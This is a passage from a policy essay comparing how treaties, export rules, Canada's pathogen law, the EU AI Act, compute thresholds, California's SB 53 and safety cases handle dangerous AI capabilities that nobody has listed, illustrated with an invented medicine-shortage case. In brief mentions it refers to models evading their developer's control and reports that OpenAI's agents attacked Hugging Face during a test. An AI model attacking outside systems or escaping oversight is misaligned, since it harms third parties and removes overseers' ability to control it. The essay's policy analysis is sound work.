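The ban proved much harder to enforce than to apply. In October 2021, the United Kingdom and 44 other states formally asked Russia to explain the Navalny poisoning. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's account, didn't address the questions. Fifty-five states repeated the request the next month, but when Kelle wrote, none had demanded the surprise inspection that the treaty allows. He also points out that an inspector who finds an unlisted chemical has to work out what its holder intends to do with it. For a listed chemical,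 the inspector can start by asking whether the holder declared it.

Copying this clause directly would do little to regulate AI developers, because the clause depends on the holder's purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model has thousands of purposes in mind, nearly all of them harmless. The clause would cover a terrorist who used the model but require nothing of the developer. The test of type and quantity applies better to AI, since a company can check whether a customer's requests fit the work the customer claims to be doing.

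US export rules include a catch-all clause that applies to suppliers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the government lists more than 3,000 items that need a licence for some or all destinations. Exporters also need a licence for an unlisted item if they know, or have reason to suspect, that it will help someone make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Officials can tell a company in writing that a particular action needs a licence, which settles any argument about what the company should have suspected. But the rules generally don't apply to published software, so they would do little about a model that anyone can download.

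### Canada's licences

Canada requires a licence for work with dangerous pathogens whether or not anyone suspects bad intent. Under the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009), a human pathogen is any micro-organism, nucleic acid or protein that is listed in an official registry or, if unlisted, falls into Risk Group 2, 3 or 4. Group 2 pathogens can cause serious disease but are unlikely to. Group 3 pathogens are likely to cause serious disease but unlikely to spread. Group 4 pathogens are likely to do both, and doctors usually have no effective treatment. A scientist who makes a new virus therefore has to work out which group it belongs to, and may need a licence even if nobody has named the virus yet.

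Canada's system covers far more laboratories than the US system, but most of them face only the lighter rules. Canada had 986 licences in force in March 2019, including 916 for Risk Group 2 and two for Risk Group 4, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *PHAC Biosecurity Program Annual Report 2018–2019* (2019). The strictest controls apply to "security sensitive biological agents", which the Government of Canada (2023) described as a subset of the pathogens in Groups 3 and 4 and certain toxins.

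The law also covers people who unintentionally produce a regulated pathogen during lawful work. They must tell the health minister without delay, then destroy the pathogen or transfer it to a licensed laboratory. If they destroy or transfer it as required, possessing it was not an offence. AI developers often produce capabilities they weren't looking for, so a similar rule might suit them well.

The rest of the system would be harder to copy. Biologists broadly agree on what it means for a disease to be serious, treatable or easy to spread, so they can usually place a new organism in a group. AI developers don't yet agree on how to measure what a model adds to a danger, as the different baselines in their frameworks show.

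### The EU's search for unlisted risks

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

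The code names four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires developers to look for others.

1. The developer draws up a list of ways the model might cause harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to consider incidents involving similar models, as well as information from the EU's AI Office and other official bodies.
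2. It decides which of these risks are systemic. A systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model. The developer also considers how fast the harm would happen and whether anyone could reverse it.
3. It adds the four named risks, whatever its own search has turned up.
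4. For each risk, it writes scenarios that describe how the harm could come about.
5. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must include open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour.
6. It compares the results with criteria for acceptable risk. For the four named risks, these must include measurable levels of capability. For a risk that the developer found itself, it may use other criteria if such levels wouldn't be suitable.
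7. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards, or delays or restricts the release. If the risk is acceptable, it can release the model, but it must report its reasoning to the AI Office and keep watching for new problems.

Listing still matters under these rules, because a named risk gets measurable levels and a newly found one may not. The main weakness is that the company itself searches for new risks. A risk assessor who reports a new danger creates work for colleagues and may delay a product. Officials can easily check whether the company wrote scenarios and ran open-ended tests, but it is much harder to tell whether it searched well.

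The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines give companies a reason to search, though the Commission would still have to show that a company missed something it should have found.

### Computing power and company size

A regulator also needs a simple way to decide which models must meet these requirements. The AI Act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26 and counts both the original training and later fine-tuning.

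A developer can estimate the number before training starts. For most language models, a good rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just above the EU's threshold and about an eighth of California's, and the calculation doesn't require knowing what the model will be able to do.

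Computing power is also easier to track than software. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* notes that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, while training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre. It says that several American universities have announced holdings of 100 to 300 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 300 of them would take about 2.6 years to reach the EU's threshold and 26 years to reach California's, so the thresholds exclude most academic research.

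Other measures of size can be much less selective. A 2023 US executive order defined dual-use foundation models partly by whether they had tens of billions of parameters. Schuett and colleagues estimated in 2024 that at least 180 publicly released models met that part of the definition, though they thought few, if any, posed serious risks.

But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. In September 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than the less capable GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. According to Epoch, OpenAI had found it could gain more from further training of a smaller model than from making the original training bigger. A computing threshold set between the two would have covered the weaker model but not the stronger one.

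This estimate comes from outside OpenAI, which hasn't published the figures, and Epoch expected OpenAI's next generation to use more computing power again. The EU's threshold is also low enough that it probably covers both models. The estimate is a good reason not to rank individual models by computing power, but a weaker reason to stop using computing power to identify the companies that regulators should watch.

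A bigger problem is that better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Suppose the amount needed falls to a third of its previous level each year. A capability that takes 10^26 training operations today would then take 10^26 / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, well below both thresholds. Regulators could lower the thresholds to keep up, but the lower thresholds would cover a growing number of ordinary models. Training figures also leave out the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer, which can greatly improve its performance.

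The AI Act allows some exceptions to its threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for instance because it has many business users, and a company above the threshold can argue that its model isn't advanced enough to count. Both exceptions require the judgement that a numerical threshold was supposed to avoid, but only in disputed cases.

California's SB 53 also considers the developer's size. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Revenue is easy to audit, and it doesn't fall when training becomes more efficient. But it mainly measures whether a company can afford the paperwork. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could train a leading model and have lighter duties than an established company with a weaker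 one.

### Outcomes and uses

For the companies it covers, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the scale of the harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

SB 53's definition is less open-ended than it looks, because it requires the harm to happen in one of three ways. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. So SB 53 also contains a short list. An unforeseen capability counts only if it leads to one of these events, no matter how many people it kills.

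SB 53 mostly requires openness, and it doesn't forbid a company from releasing a dangerous model. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

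New York's legislature tried to go further. The RAISE Act, as it passed in June 2025, would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The governor and legislature then agreed on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's, and the governor signed it that December. The final version gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

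The EU's AI Act also regulates particular uses of AI. It lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing, border control and the courts. Systems for these uses must have risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. One listed use is helping police assess whether someone will reoffend. Ganguli and colleagues found that a language model could attempt this without being trained to. Lawmakers could cover this use without knowing that a language model could attempt it, because people had been predicting reoffending by other methods for decades.

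These duties are not yet in force. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys. The same law bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images from December 2, 2026. These are among the few outputs that are harmful in any setting, so a ban can apply regardless of context.

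A list of uses fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that harm depends on the setting, and it leaves the same model free for other uses. But the list will miss uses that people invent later, and a business that puts a model to a listed use may know little about how the model works. A rule based on outcomes covers new uses too, but someone has to predict the outcome or wait for it. If they wait, the rule can punish whoever caused the harm and deter others, but it can't protect the people already hurt.

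### Safety cases

All these rules require the regulator to say in advance what would make a model subject to controls. The developer could instead be required to make a safety case, which Schuett and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is sufficiently safe in a specific setting. They recommended in 2024 that developers of the most capable models prepare one before release.

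Safety cases come from industries where accidents are rare but terrible. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the United Kingdom required operators of offshore platforms to submit safety cases to a regulator. In a safety case, the operator starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each.

An AI developer might claim that releasing a model to paying customers won't lead to mass deaths. It could support this by arguing that the model can't help a novice make a weapon, that monitoring would catch an expert who tried, and that thieves couldn't steal the model. A reviewer can then ask about harms that none of these arguments cover. The developer may not be able to name such harms, but it can point to safeguards that don't depend on naming them, such as releasing the model to a small group first and being able to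 withdraw it quickly.

How far to trust the result depends on how the claims fit together. If the argument needs all three claims, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that the argument holds is 0.95^3, or about 86 per cent. If instead any one of three safeguards could prevent the harm, and each fails 5 per cent of the time, the chance that all three fail is 0.05^3, or about 1 in 8,000. But that figure assumes that the safeguards fail independently. An unforeseen capability might defeat all three, for example if monitoring, testing and access checks were all designed to detect only weapons work.

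OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 would apply the idea earlier, while a model is still in training. The timing matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a safety case due only before release could have come too late. Training also gives the developer repeated chances to notice changes in what the model can do. But the developer has less evidence during training, and a company with an expensive data centre standing idle has a strong incentive to find the evidence sufficient.

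The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and review it. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died, even though the aircraft had a safety case. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. Offshore regulators can at least reject a bad case, and they have decades of accidents to compare it with. An AI regulator would need the power to reject a case and enough expertise to know when to do so. Current laws in California and the EU require developers to report on risks, but not to wait for anyone to approve their reasoning.

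### One unlisted capability under each rule

An invented example shows how differently these rules work. A large American company trains a model for ordinary business tasks, using 3 × 10^26 operations. The model turns out to be very good at reading trade records, prices and factory schedules, and can identify a few lawful purchases that would cut off a continent's supply of an essential medicine. Hospitals would value this skill because they could use it to decide what to stockpile. The skill is not on any list, and nobody tests for it.

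The company releases the model in March. In June a customer who plans hospital supplies notices the skill. In September a speculator uses it to buy up a key ingredient, intending to create a shortage and raise the price, and 200 patients die.

Some of the rules in the table would need adapting to this kind of harm, because the Chemical Weapons Convention and US export rules don't cover business software.

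| Rule | Does it cover the case? | When? | Who has to notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban based on purpose, like the chemical weapons treaty's | The speculator, but not the company | September | Investigators, who must prove intent |
| Supplier's duty, like the one in US export rules | The company, once it has reason to suspect the speculator | September, perhaps before the purchases | Staff who monitor accounts |
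| EU code's search for other risks | Yes, if the search finds the skill and the company judges the risk systemic | Before March, or after June if the customer reports it | The company's risk assessors |
| Computing threshold | Yes, automatically | Before training | Nobody, but nobody learns what to look for either |
| SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | No, because the deaths didn't happen in one of the three ways | Never | Nobody |
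| Outcome rule without a list of ways | Yes | Before March if the harm was foreseeable, otherwise September | The company, or a court afterwards |
| EU list of high-risk uses | No, because buying medical ingredients isn't on it | Never | Nobody |
| Safety case covering all serious harm | Yes, if the writers or reviewers think of it | Before training continues or before release | The company and its reviewers |

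Only the computing threshold applies even if no one has noticed the dangerous capability. By itself it doesn't prevent anything, because it identifies which companies must take care but not which risks they must address. It becomes useful when it triggers another duty, as in the EU, where a company whose model crosses the threshold must also search for unlisted risks.

The rules that could stop the harm before March all rely on someone inside the company thinking of a strange possibility, which they may well miss. The customer in June knows much more, having seen the model do it. A law modelled on Canada's rule for accidentally produced pathogens would help. Once the customer told the company, the company would have to tell the government promptly, and it wouldn't be penalised merely for having built a model with the skill. Officials and hospitals would then have about three months to prepare.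 Nobody would have to predict the capability, but the customer would have to recognise it as dangerous and know whom to tell.

The general safeguards in a safety case might also help. A company that monitored accounts for any plan to cause serious harm could catch the speculator in September, even if its staff had never thought about medicine shortages.

### Are open-ended duties too vague?

The usual objection is that a company can't obey a rule if it doesn't know what the rule covers. A laboratory can see from a list that it must register to handle plague, but a developer learns very little from a duty to prevent all serious harm. Cautious companies may block useful work, while bolder ones may do almost nothing and argue about the wording later. A regulator that knows less about the model than the developer does will struggle to prove that a danger was foreseeable. Scientists have made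 similar complaints about the 2026 US policy on risky biology. Russia's handling of questions about Navalny shows how long a determined party can avoid answering.

One reply is that a law can be precise about known dangers and open-ended about the rest. In Canada, nobody can be convicted of an offence involving a listed pathogen unless the registry was reasonably accessible to them and showed the pathogen's risk group. For an unlisted pathogen, the prosecution still has to show that the person knowingly worked with it without a licence. The health minister can also add the pathogen to the registry, and anyone who holds it then has 30 days to get a licence, transfer it or dispose of it. US export officials do something similar for a single company by sending it a letter. In both cases the general duty covers the danger at first, and officials make the duty more specific once they understand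 the danger.

Regulators can also enforce a duty to search for dangerous capabilities more easily than a duty to identify them correctly. An official can ask to see the scenarios a company wrote, the open-ended tests it ran and the reports it received from customers, and can penalise a company that skipped the work or hid the results. A careless search with tidy paperwork could still pass, as the Nimrod case shows. Outside reviewers would help, especially if they could run their own tests.

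Defenders of open-ended duties can add that lists are less precise than they look. Anthropic's threshold for help with biological weapons included a number, yet it was still debatable whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet had crossed it. Courts also routinely apply general standards. British employers have had to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable" since 1974, and inspectors and judges have gradually worked out what that means for particular machines and workplaces. But they have had half a century of accidents and court cases to learn from, while AI regulators have had very few of either.

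These replies are most convincing for duties to search, keep records, report discoveries and take ordinary precautions, where a company that guesses wrong can usually correct its mistake at modest cost. They are less convincing for a ban on releasing a model, or for criminal penalties, because a company could lose its main product or someone could go to prison over a wrong guess. New York's original ban left companies to decide what counted as an "unreasonable" risk, with no past decisions to guide them. A regulator could make such a ban fairer by telling a company before release that a model was too risky, and why, but it would need access to the model early enough to assess the risk.
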